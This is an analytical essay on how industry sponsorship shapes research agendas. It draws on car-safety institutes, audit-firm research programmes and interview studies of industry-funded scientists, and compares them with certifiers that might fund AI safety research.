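William Haddon, a doctor who became the first head of the federal road safety agency in 1966, devised a grid for analysing injuries. Its rows usually divide a crash into phases, and its columns separate the people, the vehicle and the surroundings. The entries below are examples.

| | People | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Driving lessons | Automatic emergency braking | Longer yellow lights |
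| During the crash | Wearing a seat belt | Air bags | Roadsides without solid obstacles |
| After the crash | Knowing first aid | Fuel tanks that do not leak | Fast ambulances |

Research on careful driving belongs in the top left cell, and campaigns to make people wear seat belts belong in the cell below it. Neither addresses the other seven cells.

To test Nader's charge, one could use a research centre's records to sort its projects into the grid's nine cells, then compare them with the projects of a similar centre that had a different sponsor. An empty cell would not prove bias, because some cells offer more chances to save lives than others and no centre can study everything.

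### Ten million dollars for Michigan

Ford, General Motors (GM) and the Automobile Manufacturers Association funded Michigan's Highway Safety Research Institute with $10 million, worth roughly $100 million today. The institute is now the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI).

The companies' motives are unclear. The Senate had begun hearings on road safety in March 1965, so a large gift might have helped the companies argue that they could deal with the problem themselves. But there was also a real problem to study. Road deaths per 100,000 people rose by 20% between 1960 and 1965, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway safety research and automated vehicle testing join forces at U-Michigan* (2025).

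Accounts of the companies' politics also seem to conflict. SNAC's archival history, *University of Michigan. Transportation Research Institute*, says the companies were "strongly lobbying for a federal program" when they approached the university. Kelley writes that the industry pressed for self-regulation until Congress overruled it in 1966. Both accounts could be right if the companies wanted federal spending on road safety but not federal rules on car design.

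The university set up a faculty committee to develop the research programme, so the donors did not formally choose the projects. Of the gift, $4 million paid for a building and laboratories, and the other $6 million supported research until 1972. This gave the institute several years of secure funding, but its staff knew that the money would run out and that car companies were among the most likely sources of more.

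The institute aimed to reduce deaths and injuries, become a centre of engineering and scientific knowledge about road safety, and contribute to the university's teaching. Its founding mission covered people, vehicles and the environments they operate in, according to UMTRI's own history. Those are the three columns of Haddon's grid, so the donors had not paid for an institute confined to drivers.

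UMTRI later did a good deal of work on vehicles. In the 1970s its researchers began to make crash-test dummies more realistic, including child dummies. Their measurements of drivers' bodies and posture have guided the design of adult dummies for nearly 40 years. Work on restraints led to the standard child-seat anchor points now in American cars. Other researchers studied how vehicles handle, and in the 1990s some of that work led to a company that sold simulation software to car makers.

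However, UMTRI did much of this work after the original gift had run out, and some of the money came from government. The Online Books Page lists the US Consumer Product Safety Commission as a co-author of the institute's 1977 report on children's body sizes for product design. In 2012, UMTRI began a $25 million trial with the Department of Transportation, in which 2,800 people drove cars that exchanged signals with one another and with roadside equipment.

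*UMTRI*, an undated profile by the ATLAS Center, a research partnership that included the institute, puts the institute's research programme at $10 million a year, with a "substantial share" from government contracts. That is as much each year as the founding gift, without adjusting for inflation. Government may have become the dominant sponsor, but a "substantial share" could be less than half, and SNAC's history describes the car industry's share as still significant in the 1990s.

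UMTRI's record therefore shows that a gift from car makers did not permanently confine an institute to studying drivers. It is weaker evidence of what the car makers wanted to fund, because public contracts shaped so much of the later work. A list of the projects that the first $6 million supported would be better evidence.

A more recent UMTRI study is an example of vehicle research that a car maker has reason to support. GM worked with the institute to find out whether some of its safety features prevented crashes. Cars with automatic emergency braking and a collision alert had 42% fewer crashes in which they hit the rear of another vehicle. GM then made five such features standard on most of its 2023 models. The study may well have helped to save lives, but it did not test whether GM's cars were more dangerous than a rival's. Drug companies likewise seldom pay to test their products against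 a strong competitor.

### Centres that named the brands

North Carolina's legislature established a road safety research centre in 1965, the year of the Michigan gift, and it opened at the state university a year later. In 1968 the centre compared how badly unbelted drivers of different car brands were hurt in crashes. The UNC Highway Safety Research Center's *HSRC Timeline* calls this the first scientifically based comparison of its kind.

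The later milestones of North Carolina's centre, which was founded with public money, mostly concern people rather than vehicles. Its researchers designed a licensing system that gives new drivers privileges in stages, studied young school bus drivers, measured students' drinking and helped to run a campaign for seat belt use. More recent projects promote walking and cycling. On this record, the state's centre looks more like Nader's caricature than the car makers' institute does, which is evidence against the idea that only public funding left a centre free to study vehicles.

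The most likely reason is that state governments issue driving licences and decide whether people must wear seat belts, while the federal government has set safety standards for new cars since 1966. A state centre that studied drivers could expect its own legislature to use the results, as North Carolina's did when it passed its child restraint and seat belt laws. Academics near a certifier might likewise turn to test methods because the certifier is ready to use the results.

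Insurers made it routine to compare car brands. Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, at first to fund academics and other organisations. Ten years later its board turned it into a research body, and Haddon left government to lead it. IIHS's *Who we are* describes crash tests that exposed fires caused by leaking fuel systems, and others that showed how easily the Jeep CJ rolled over. An affiliate founded in 1972 publishes insurance losses by make and model. When IIHS began issuing crash ratings in 1995, about half of the vehicles it tested did badly.

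Insurers benefit from such research because fewer and milder crashes mean smaller claims. They had the same incentive before 1969, but at that time they supported driver education, and Nader accused them of having known about unsafe designs for years. A sponsor's financial interest therefore doesn't determine what it will fund. New federal law, Haddon's arrival and the spread of his ideas may each have helped change IIHS's agenda, but we can't tell from one institute's history how much each contributed.

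Like a certifier, IIHS grades products against published tests and gives awards to the best. Car makers design vehicles with those tests in mind. The results show both the power and the limits of an auditable question. By the 2013 model year, nearly all vehicles earned a good rating in the original frontal test, but most did poorly at first when IIHS introduced another in which a smaller part of the car's front strikes the barrier. Makers then strengthened the driver's side, so IIHS added a version of the test for the passenger's side.

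Insurers have a reason to keep funding harder tests because they pay part of the cost when cars that passed the old tests injure people. A certifier paid by manufacturers has a less direct reason to find fault with its own test, though it might do so to protect its reputation or sell a new service.

### The Health Effects Institute's barriers

Car makers also fund research into the harm their exhaust does. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required them to test the health effects of emissions. Relations between the companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were poor at the time, and *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes the result as "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which Dan Greenbaum later led, to commission research that both could trust. They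 agreed to split the cost of its core programme equally.

| Decision | Who makes it | Sponsors' part |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | EPA's head and the main industry sponsors agree on the members | Approval |
| Priorities for the next five years | HEI, which also consults scientists and environmental groups | Advice |
| Which studies to fund | A research committee, which the board appoints | None |
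| How to interpret the results | A separate review committee, which the board appoints | None |
| Whether to publish | HEI publishes all results, and researchers may publish independently | None |

Nobody on HEI's research committee may work for EPA or the main industry funders, according to the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023). HEI also takes no positions on policy, because people might otherwise suspect that its later studies were meant to defend them.

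These barriers protect well against outcome effects, and HEI has published findings that car makers are unlikely to have welcomed. In the late 1990s, EPA was considering a limit on fine particles in the air, based largely on two studies. EPA, industry and Congress all asked for a reanalysis, and HEI confirmed the original conclusions. Later, at its sponsors' urging, HEI funded three teams to study low levels of fine particles, using data on 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. All three teams found that these low levels were associated with harm to health. Greenbaum chose these examples while he was HEI's president, so they probably show HEI at its best.

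HEI deliberately gives sponsors a say in the research agenda. In *Project History and Organization*, Watson (1988) describes how HEI planned its research in the mid-1980s. It asked specialists to write papers on what scientists needed to learn about exhaust and health. In autumn 1985 the specialists presented their outlines in Dearborn, Michigan, where the audience, which included the sponsors, could comment. Three of the nearly 50 outside scientists who reviewed the drafts worked for Ford or GM. Watson records no attempt by a sponsor to remove a topic, but an official account would be unlikely to mention one.

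Some topics dropped out for ordinary reasons. The planners left out birth defects and kidney disorders because their connection with exhaust was less clearly established. That is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it also means that nobody plans to collect more evidence on subjects that have little. A funder of AI safety research could likewise pass over alignment, without any commercial motive, because nobody had yet shown which approaches worked.

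HEI's charter was more restrictive, allowing research only on the health effects of vehicle emissions. Like the terms of BP's programme in the Gulf of Mexico, it fixed the general subject before any committee met.

GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that HEI's research was high quality. EPA rated at least 44% of it as highly relevant to current regulation and policy. This modest figure suggests that EPA, at least, was not dictating the agenda. GAO thought that more open discussion between EPA and HEI could produce more projects that both considered relevant.

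The balance between sponsors may be changing. EPA's grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million a year later, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). Industry contributions, some of which may come from outside the car business, stayed at about $5.3 million. If the gap between EPA and industry funding persists, researchers could check whether HEI's priorities move toward those of its industry sponsors. EPA still has other influence because it also paid HEI $5.1 million for energy research in the year to June 2025.

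A similar body for AI safety would let a government help choose research topics, whereas a common fund that only certifiers paid into would not. The government could then ask for alignment research even if no certifier did.

### Toyota's choice of topics

Toyota keeps more control over the questions it funds. It started its Collaborative Safety Research Center in January 2011 and promised $50 million over five years. The first partners were UMTRI, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute and the research institute of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Early priorities included distracted driving, protecting children, teenagers and older people, and using crash data to speed the adoption of active safety systems, according to the University of Michigan's *UMTRI collaborates with Toyota on new safety research center* (2011).

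Toyota's *Nine projects begin CSRC's next phase of automotive safety research* reports that the centre spent up to $85 million on 85 projects with more than 30 institutions over its first ten years. Toyota has now allocated $115 million through 2026.

Toyota's *What We Do* explains that the centre's own researchers work with Toyota engineers and outside experts to identify important questions, and then look for academics who already have relevant expertise. Toyota's researchers stay at the company, whereas Automotive Fleet reported that some GM engineers have spent a day a week in laboratories at the University of Michigan's hospital. Toyota's centre shares its findings openly, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result, but the company still chooses the questions.

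Toyota's topics do not fit a simple version of Nader's charge either, because they cover crash avoidance and injuries as well as driver behaviour. A recent project with Auburn University is about how touchscreens and other controls affect distraction, which treats distraction partly as a problem of vehicle design. Another, with the University of Virginia, is about which features of a truck's front end could better protect pedestrians.

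IIHS has also studied truck fronts, and found that vehicles with tall or blunt front ends are more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit than vehicles with short, sloping ones. Research on either Toyota's question or the insurers' can lead to a better truck, but the insurers' research also helps buyers see which vehicles to avoid. Both questions are about vehicles, so someone counting research topics would put them in the same cell of Haddon's grid and miss this difference. Someone counting AI safety papers could make a similar mistake by treating a study of how to improve a certifier's test and a study of whether the test predicts accidents as the same topic.

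### What archives can reveal about intent

Private documents can contradict a company's public explanation. Shortly before Nader's book appeared, GM had an attorney hire private detectives to investigate him. GM told the press that it had made a routine inquiry into whether he was working for people who were suing it. Nader then sued GM, and the case revealed a recording that one detective had secretly made. On it, the attorney said that GM's people wanted "to get something, somewhere, on this guy" and "to shut him up". GM settled for $425,000 in 1970 without admitting wrongdoing.

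The recording is strong evidence that someone at GM wanted to silence a critic. It does not show why GM gave money to Michigan in the same year, since a company can harass one person and sincerely support research elsewhere. The recording also survived by luck. If a detective had not made it, or Nader had not gone to court, historians might have only GM's press release.

To learn what the Michigan donors intended, a historian would want their letters to the university, the faculty committee's minutes, the proposals it rejected, and any complaints from the companies about particular studies. The published histories of these centres are a poor substitute, because the centres wrote most of them, and someone compiling an anniversary timeline has little reason to mention a project that a sponsor refused to fund.

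A few such histories cannot show how often industry money narrows research. Three of the bodies here (UMTRI, HEI and Toyota's centre) took money from car makers, and all three funded or carried out work on vehicles or their exhaust. But even a random sample of three industry-funded centres would be too small to confidently rule out that most avoid studying their sponsor's product. If 63% of centres avoided it, the chance of picking three that did not would still be about 5% (0.37³).

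These three are also large, well documented and old enough to have written their own histories, so they are not a random sample. A centre that a company quietly closed after an unwelcome finding would be much harder to find. Estimating the rate of such closures would require a list of all the centres that car makers funded, including those that closed, and a comparison with similar centres that they did not fund.

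## What audit firms got when they paid for research on auditing

Accounting firms have paid academics to study auditing since at least 1976. In three published lists of the work they supported, most projects study how auditors can do their job better, and few study whether the market for audits works. This funding is the closest precedent for certifiers' grants in AI safety, because the sponsors belong to the assurance industry and paid for research on assurance.

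An auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors and lenders can trust them, and the company usually pays for the audit. Researchers can ask how auditors could catch more errors, or whether auditors have good enough reasons to look for them. An audit firm can use answers to the first question in its work, while answers to the second might lead to laws that reduce its business.

### KPMG's grants, 1976 to 1993

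KPMG Peat Marwick, now KPMG, ran a programme called "Research Opportunities in Auditing" from 1976 to 1993. It gave academics money, the time of its partners and staff, and data from actual audits. Academics could get money elsewhere, but only accounting firms and their clients could supply those data.

Ashton and colleagues (1997), in *Contributions of the "Research Opportunities in Auditing" Program*, surveyed grant recipients. They also used other records to work out how much attention the projects gave to different auditing issues and how often they used different research methods. The projects covered many issues, and Ashton and colleagues concluded that the programme had a "leveraging effect", meaning it influenced auditing research beyond the projects it directly supported.

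This is some evidence that a firm's grants can help a field grow, but a survey of recipients is a poor way to find neglected questions. Suppose a university had two young researchers in 1976, one studying how auditors choose samples and the other studying competition between audit firms. KPMG funded the first, who won a permanent post and trained five students. The second found no funding and left for a bank. A survey of recipients would show the five students but not the researcher who left.

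Recipients also have reason to think well of a programme that helped their careers. Even an honest recipient may not know what they would have studied without the grant. It would be more informative to compare the subjects covered in accounting journals before 1976, during the programme and after 1993.

### The Center for Audit Quality's wanted topics

The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) is an American policy organisation affiliated with the national institute of accountants. Eight large accounting firms sit on its governing board, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). According to the CAQ's *Research Advisory Board Grant Program* (2024), a board of academics and members of the profession awarded 49 research grants between 2009 and 2021. The programme has since closed.

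The grants were small. The Center for Audit Quality's *Request for Proposals* (2015) offered about $200,000 in total for the 2016 round and required universities to waive their usual overhead charge. Split evenly among four projects, that would be about $50,000 each. But accounting professors don't need laboratories, so even a grant of that size could affect which project they choose next.

The centre published a list of the topics it wanted. For 2016 these included:

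- data analytics
- fraud
- difficult accounting estimates
- "professional skepticism", an auditor's willingness to question what managers say
- audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's auditor
- the value of the audit, including what investors and lenders gain from it

A list like this can influence researchers who never receive money. In 2014 the centre received 36 proposals and funded four, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *CAQ grants funding to four research projects* (2014). With so few proposals funded, applicants had good reason to choose a topic from the list, and some of the 32 unsuccessful teams may have pursued their projects anyway. Comparing funded and unfunded researchers would miss this effect.

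Of the requested topics, the value of the audit came closest to the question of whether the audit market works. Accounting Today's *CAQ issues request for 2019 audit research proposals* still included it, but the 2020 topics in Accounting Today's *CAQ looks to fund new audit and accounting research projects* and the 2021 topics in the Center for Audit Quality's *RAB Request for Proposals* did not. None of the lists for 2016, 2019, 2020 or 2021 included competition between audit firms, the sale of consulting to audit clients, or who should appoint the auditor.

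This is more direct evidence of the centre's preferences than most evidence on sponsors, but it doesn't show that the centre rejected those subjects. In its 2016 call, the centre accepted other topics "that would be helpful to practice", and in its 2021 call it invited research on policy and regulation. The centre may also have left out questions that academics could already study with public data.

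### A Dutch foundation with money and files

The Foundation for Auditing Research (FAR) began in the Netherlands in October 2015, after accounting scandals and critical findings from the financial regulator. A working group set up by the accountants' professional body had recommended an independent research institute. *A view from practice* (Bik, 2016) reports that the country's eight largest audit firms took the initiative and supplied both money and confidential data. By 2019, ten firms supplied both (Foundation for Auditing Research, 2019).

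Academics run FAR. Its chair, Henriëtte Prast, and its two managing directors, Olof Bik and Jan Bouwens, were all professors in 2019. FAR issues research questions and invites groups from around the world to work on them. But the firms help shape some of those questions, because senior auditors and academics draw up parts of the agenda in joint working groups. The firms also arrange access to their data for what Bik calls "well-defined research projects". In practice, a study that needs this data requires FAR's support and the firms' cooperation.

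Bouwens said in an interview with Quadackers (2022), in *Zeven jaar FAR* ("Seven years of FAR"), that the firms have to feel comfortable sharing data that could, in principle, reveal how good their audits are. It must therefore be impossible to trace the data to a particular firm or client. Arranging this securely took at least a year and a half. Bouwens added that researchers have no interest in identifying firms, because they are looking for general patterns.

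That is probably true of most researchers, but someone choosing an auditor would like to know which firms do poor work. American insurers helped car buyers by naming the models that did badly in crash tests. A study that uses anonymous files can show that audits go wrong when teams are overworked, but the public can't learn from it which firms those teams belong to.

Bosman (2021), in *The measurement of audit quality in the Netherlands*, counted 34 FAR research projects and 17 doctoral posts that FAR had helped to fund. The profession pays half the cost of a doctoral post and the university pays the rest.

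Bouwens told Quadackers that one of FAR's first goals was to get as many university departments as possible to invest in auditing research. FAR was thus openly trying to produce an agenda effect. The matching money could also displace other research, since a department that pays for half an auditing student may have less to spend on a student of tax or corporate fraud. To know whether this happened, one would need the departments' budgets and what they had planned to do without FAR.

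### How to audit better, and whether the market works

The table below roughly classifies the listed funded work by topic. Market questions include who appoints and pays the auditor, competition, prices, conflicts of interest, audit firms' commercial incentives, and whether requiring audits by law is worthwhile. The American rows cover published papers, classified by their titles. The Dutch row covers the projects on FAR's May 2019 list, classified by their stated aims.

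| Source of support | How to audit better | Whether the market works | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Audit Quality grants (34 papers) | 26 | 3 | 5 |
| American programme giving access to auditors (13 papers) | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Foundation for Auditing Research (26 projects) | 21 | 5 | 0 |

The first group includes studies of how auditors remember signs of fraud and why junior auditors copy senior ones. One of the Center for Audit Quality's three market papers is about former partners of an audit firm who join a client's audit committee. FAR's five market projects include one on whether requiring two firms to audit the same company would improve competition and one on whether auditors' commercial motives conflict with their professional ones.

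Another reader might classify several papers differently, but would probably still put far more in the first column than in the second. The zero in the middle row means little, because that programme accepts only studies that use auditors as participants. Two of the programme's papers also appear in the Center for Audit Quality's list.

The larger problem is the lack of a baseline, since auditing academics might mostly study how to audit no matter who pays them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, brings in academic economists for a year at a time. The PCAOB's *The Custodians of Audit Knowledge* reports 18 fellows so far. Its examples of their research include how mergers between audit firms affect competition, which is clearly a market question, but also how auditors divide their hours and use specialists, which any audit firm would be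 glad to know. If the regulator's fellows study much the same things as the firms' grantees, the firms' money may explain little of what the grantees study.

The firms' money also did not prevent unwelcome findings. Jere Francis and Paul Michas, whose paper is on the Center for Audit Quality's list, found that when an audit office has one serious failure, its other audits tend to be worse for up to five years. The result did not hold for the largest Big Four offices.

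The lists show signs of selection, because some names recur. Jessen Hobson of the University of Illinois has a paper on the Center for Audit Quality's list and a project on FAR's. Hobson also shared a $30,000 KPMG grant to study how charts affect auditors' judgements, according to the University of Illinois' *Anderson, Hobson, and Peecher Awarded KPMG Academic Research Panel Grant* (2017). Ashley Austin has papers on both American lists, and later received a PwC grant for research on making auditors sceptical enough of AI-generated financial reports, according to the University of Richmond (2024). Good researchers tend to win grants from many funders, so the repeated names don't show that the sponsors sought a particular view. But they suggest that the firms mostly supported people who already worked on auditors' judgement.

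### Who appoints the auditor, and who owns the firm

The Foundation for Auditing Research (FAR) has gone further than the American lists toward asking who should choose the auditor. Its *Reactie op Green Paper "Structuurmodellen Accountancy"* (2018) suggested testing what would happen if a separate public body appointed auditors, perhaps for town councils or in health care. This would have tried one part of the Gujarat reforms in a rich country by taking the choice of auditor away from the client. The results could have threatened the way FAR's sponsors win clients.

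FAR's May 2019 list still described the experiment as something to plan for the next meeting, with no research team. A literature review on another question from the same agenda, whether selling consulting harms audits, had come out a year earlier. This difference isn't good evidence that the firms blocked the experiment, because writing a review is much easier than persuading a government to change how it appoints auditors.

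Consulting matters a great deal to the sponsors. Deloitte, for example, earned $50.2 billion worldwide in 2021, only $10.5 billion of it from audit and other assurance. Prast, Bik and Bouwens (2019) sent a Dutch government commission a list of FAR's contributions to the debate. The list includes an article that Bouwens wrote for the *Financial Times* in March 2018, titled "Evidence does not support 'conflict of interest' worries". FAR published the literature review, also by Bouwens, two months after that article.

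Bouwens may well be right. But when a director of a body that audit firms fund publicly says a worry about those firms is unfounded, a critic can reasonably ask for a second opinion from someone without that tie. This concern is about an outcome effect, since FAR did take up the question.

A grant in 2026 is a better test of which questions FAR will fund. Private equity funds, which buy companies in the hope of selling them later at a profit, have been investing in accounting firms. Critics fear that pressure for quick returns will make auditors less independent, while supporters expect the money to pay for better technology. The University of Amsterdam's *ABS researcher receives grant for auditing research* (2026) describes a FAR project that will study the effects in three places:

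- *Partners*: who gets promoted, who leaves and what they have to gain financially
- *Firms*: whether they keep qualified auditors, buy technology and change their mix of clients
- *Clients*: whether the quality and price of their audits change

This question is about the market, and the answer could embarrass audit firms. The grant is therefore evidence against the strong claim that an industry-funded body will fund only advice on technique. It is weaker evidence about the largest sponsors, the Big Four, because the project covers their small and mid-sized competitors. The project is also limited to who should own an audit firm and does not address whether the client should pay it.

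Outside interest probably helped put the topic on the agenda. In August, NASBA (2026), the association of American state boards of accountancy, announced research grants that also cover private equity in accounting firms. The FAR grant fits the pattern of selection too, since its leader, Ulrike Thuerheimer, was already on three of the projects in FAR's 2019 list.

### How access to data can steer more than cash

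A researcher who loses one sponsor's money can look for another sponsor, but only an audit firm can supply its files. Suppose a government pays a professor to study whether auditors overlook errors when a client also buys consulting. Published accounts can answer part of the question, but the professor needs the firms' files to see which errors the auditors found but let pass. Any firm can refuse to share them, so the firms can stop a project they aren't paying for. Because no paper would result, a later count of research topics would miss the project.

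The contents of the files also influence which questions researchers study, even if no one refuses a request. The files record how teams worked and what they found under the present system, but contain nothing about audits under an untried system, such as one where a public body appoints the auditor. A researcher who has waited years for the files will naturally look for questions that can be answered with them.

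Jere Francis, whose professorship at Maastricht University FAR half funds, has described such a change. In *Going big, going small, strategies for researching audit quality* (2022), he recalls starting out as an economist who used public data to ask basic questions, such as why anyone wants an audit. He then compared firms, offices and eventually individual partners, and used to tell his doctoral students that he was running out of data. FAR offered him access to the inside of audit firms. Francis now sees himself as "more of a management scientist", and has surveyed 1,608 partners and managers at the ten firms about their personalities and leadership.

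Francis gives a scientific reason for the change. He and two colleagues studied British audits to see what explained differences in their quality. Most of the explained variation came from the clients. Individual partners accounted for about 25%, offices for 6–9% and firms for only 1–4%. If partners and their teams matter that much, a researcher should want to study them, and only the firms can give access to them. The evidence and the access to data were both reasons to make the change, so his career alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

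Some of Francis's research inside the firms is unflattering to them. More conscientious auditors scored lower on commercial skills, while those with more of the dysfunctional traits that psychologists call the "Dark Triad" scored higher. Still, his practical lessons are mostly about hiring, training and how partners should lead their teams, which a firm can act on without a change in the law.

The American access programme shows where in the process firms can have influence. The American Accounting Association's *Access to Audit Personnel* sets out the steps:

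1. Academics rate each proposal for scientific quality and choose which ones go forward.
2. Senior partners from the firms rate those proposals for their relevance to practice.
3. The two groups combine their ratings and meet to pick the winners.
4. Each of the eight firms reviews the winners' questionnaires or test materials, and may suggest changes.

Academics have real power in this process, because a proposal they reject never reaches the partners. But the partners can reject a sound proposal that they consider irrelevant, and many of them might think that of a study on whether clients should stop choosing their auditors. The largest projects have used 210 auditors for at most 45 minutes each, a total of about 158 hours. That is little time for eight large firms to give, but a professor could hardly arrange it without them.

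Defenders of these arrangements can fairly say that much of this research would not otherwise exist. Bouwens says that earlier Dutch studies were sound but looked at audit firms only from the outside. Francis writes that FAR has "revolutionized audit research". This is a good defence unless access to the firms' files draws in researchers who would otherwise have studied the audit market.

Buijink and Janssen, accounting academics who have contributed to FAR's work, are less convinced that the files are essential. They call the Dutch audit market "a glass house" because regulation has forced so much disclosure, and argue that economists could learn a lot from public information. They find it striking that research plays such a small part in the public debate.

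Bosman's survey of the available data suggests that some information about auditing is still out of researchers' reach. The regulator does not publish its findings on individual audits. Courts remove the names from cases against auditors, and the insolvency register deletes its records after six months, which makes it hard to check whether auditors warned of a bankruptcy. Bosman recommends keeping bankruptcy records for longer, at least for medium-sized and large companies. Each change like this would let academics study the market without asking the firms for data, and would probably do more for their independence than replacing the firms' grants with public ones.

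Michael Power argues that organisations reshape their work to suit auditors. This raises the question of whether a client would be better run with less auditing, which is also hard to answer from the firms' files.

A certifier holds test results, inspection reports and records of what went wrong with the machines it approved. An academic who wants to know how robots fail in practice might accept many conditions to see these files, so a certifier could use them to draw academics toward studying certified machines. It has no comparable way to stop them from studying alignment, because the companies that build the most capable AI models control the equivalent material, which is the models' inner workings.

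## Interviews and surveys on researchers who work across the industry boundary

In the most detailed interviews on early industry grants, researchers said funders never interfered with the work they paid for. They also described how a first grant led to more industry money, advisory posts and new collaborators. No published study seems to have measured whether a university AI group changes its topics when a certifier places staff there. The closest evidence comes from car safety, the life sciences and alcohol research, and from agreements that put outside evaluators inside AI companies in late 2026.

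### Who controls what under each arrangement

Contracts for embedded researchers differ, so the table gives only common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sets the question | Who owns the data | Who can delay publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee on secondment to a university | Usually the university group | Usually the university, except for data the company brings | The company, if the work uses its data |
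| Joint post | Each employer, for its part of the job | Each employer, for its part of the job | The company, if the work uses its data |
| Doctorate paid for by a company | The supervisor and the company, often before the student arrives | Depends on the contract | Often the company, for a fixed period |
| Academic on leave at a company | The company | The company | The company |
| Outside assessor working inside a company | The assessor and the company together | The company | The company, within agreed limits |

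A company's power to delay a paper can affect which topics researchers choose. A doctoral student who needs two publications to get a job has a reason to avoid a project if a company could delay the paper for six months.

Company-funded doctorates probably affect topics most directly, because the sponsor can help choose the subject. Certifiers fund doctorates this way too, as the classification society DNV does at the University of York. An engineer on secondment has no formal power over the host group's research, but can tell the group every week which results the company could use.

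### GM engineers in a Michigan hospital

GM sent engineers to the International Center of Automotive Medicine, a research centre at the University of Michigan's hospital. In 2012, Automotive Fleet reported that 25 GM safety staff had taken part in the centre's fellowship over the previous decade. At the time, three were spending a day a week there, attending operations and dissections to see what crashes do to the body.

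The centre's director, the surgeon Stewart Wang, said the engineers had pushed him by "demanding mathematically specific injury data" for new test methods. This is a rare first-hand account of embedded staff changing how an academic works. A surgeon can treat a broken thigh without knowing exactly how much force broke it, but an engineer designing a crash test needs a number to use as a limit. The visiting engineers therefore drew the centre toward questions whose answers could be audited.

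They don't seem to have drawn it away from its subject, since Wang described its purpose as preventing injuries. Through the collaboration, the centre also measured tens of thousands of body scans of crash victims, which helped GM design knee padding and seat belts and, according to the article, allowed more precise medical care. But the article reads like publicity. It lists GM's safety awards and uses a photograph taken for the company, so it probably wouldn't mention any project the centre had dropped.

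### How many scientists consider the market

The best-known survey on this subject appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1996. David Blumenthal, a health policy researcher, and colleagues heard from about 2,000 life scientists at 50 American universities, a response rate of 65%. Among those with industry support, 35% said they had taken commercial considerations into account when choosing research topics, compared with 14% of those without it.

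If industry money had caused the whole difference, it would have affected about one in five of the scientists who received it. It probably affected fewer, because companies prefer to fund people who already think about commercial uses. Scientists can also consider the market and still choose the same topic. The survey also found that scientists with industry support published more papers than those without it, which suggests a benefit, or at least no general harm to output.

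The result fits the shift toward applied work that researchers reported in Fabbri's review. Neither can show when the shift began; that requires people's accounts of their careers.

### Seven careers that began with alcohol-industry grants

Mitchell and McCambridge (2021), in *The ‘snowball effect’*, collected such accounts from alcohol researchers. They invited 44 researchers to take part in a larger study, and 37 (84%) agreed. Of the 37, seven had first received alcohol-industry money early in their careers, 16 had formed ties with the industry later, and 14 had neither taken its money nor worked with it. The 2021 paper is about the first seven, whom Mitchell interviewed in 2019 for between 60 and 105 minutes each about careers that had begun between about 1970 and 2010.

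Much of the money came through grant-making bodies that stood between the companies and the researchers, somewhat as certifiers' foundations do. The Brewers of Europe, a trade association, funded one of these bodies, and mostly American companies funded another. All seven interviewees said that nobody interfered with their work once they had a grant. One said the money never had "strings attached". They nevertheless described several ways in which a small grant could lead to further involvement:

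1. A supervisor or colleague who already had industry money introduced the young researcher to the funder, or the researcher saw that others were applying and did the same.
2. The grant paid for a conference trip or for an idea at too early a stage for a public research council.
3. Results from the first project helped the researcher win public money.
4. Colleagues who knew about the grant suggested similar studies.
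5. The industry bodies invited the researcher to join committees and attend events, where they met people who could fund more work.

Five of the seven were invited to advise industry bodies, and all accepted. Some of these roles involved deciding who got the next grants. Five also attended industry-funded events. Some later grants came through these relationships instead of open competitions. One researcher who sat on the scientific committee of an industry-funded organisation described simply telling the organisation about an idea and writing a proposal, which it would fund if it was interested.

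A funder can influence a field this way without instructing anyone. It funds the ideas it likes, and the researchers who proposed them gain publications and contacts. The third step also fits Holman and Bruner's model, which predicts that a public agency adds to the sponsor's influence when it rewards industry-funded output.

The interviews contain evidence that industry funding benefited the researchers. All seven went on to win grants from non-industry sources such as governments and charities. One said of an early award, "If I hadn't got that grant, my career would have looked very different". Many people would call that a success for the funder, but researchers would also describe their careers this way if industry funding were selecting who advanced. Most of the researchers also said their industry ties later damaged their reputations, and some had stopped taking the money.

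A sample of seven is too small to show how common any of this is. Some interviewees were recalling decisions from decades earlier. All of them were still researching alcohol, so the sample leaves out anyone who left the field after taking a grant or failing to get one. Some had come to believe that industry funding harmed research agendas, but the study did not compare what they studied before and after their grants.

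The wider literature is mostly opinion. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* (McCambridge and Mialon, 2018) reviewed 161 publications from 1980 to 2016 that discussed the industry's role in alcohol research. Most expressed serious concerns and some disagreed, but few reported research that could settle the matter. Before publishing, the two sent their results to eight researchers with differing views. Of the seven who replied, six thought the treatment fair or made helpful suggestions, and one called the tone "adversarial and accusatory". McCambridge has studied the industry's conduct for years, which may have made some of the later interviewees more guarded and others more eager to confess.

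Two of the industry's grant-making bodies closed, one in 2014 and the other in 2020. Following their former grantees would show whether they kept studying the same topics after the funding ended.

### Why people may not notice influence on their own choices

Researchers can more easily report that a sponsor phoned to complain about a result than that funding changed which questions they studied, because they have no memory of the work they would otherwise have done.

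Suppose a student is equally curious about robot grippers and deceptive language models, but only the robotics group has a place, funded by a certifier's grant. Five years later, the student knows a great deal about grippers, has friends who work on them and finds them fascinating. If an interviewer asks why they study grippers, the student will truthfully say that the subject interests them, and will see that interest as their own, even though the grant helped create it.

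Influence is even harder to notice when everyone around a researcher takes the same money, because people tend to remember a decision less well if they never had to argue about it. The alcohol researchers recalled that applying for industry funding had seemed unremarkable, partly because their supervisors and peers did it.

This makes a denial of influence weak evidence against an agenda effect, but not evidence for one. If critics explain away every denial, no interview could count against their view. Researchers can also exaggerate influence, for example if they have since turned against a sponsor and want to explain work they regret. A better method would be to ask grant applicants to write down their next three projects before the funder decides, then compare those plans with what the winners and losers went on to do. This would not rely on anyone's memory or self-knowledge.

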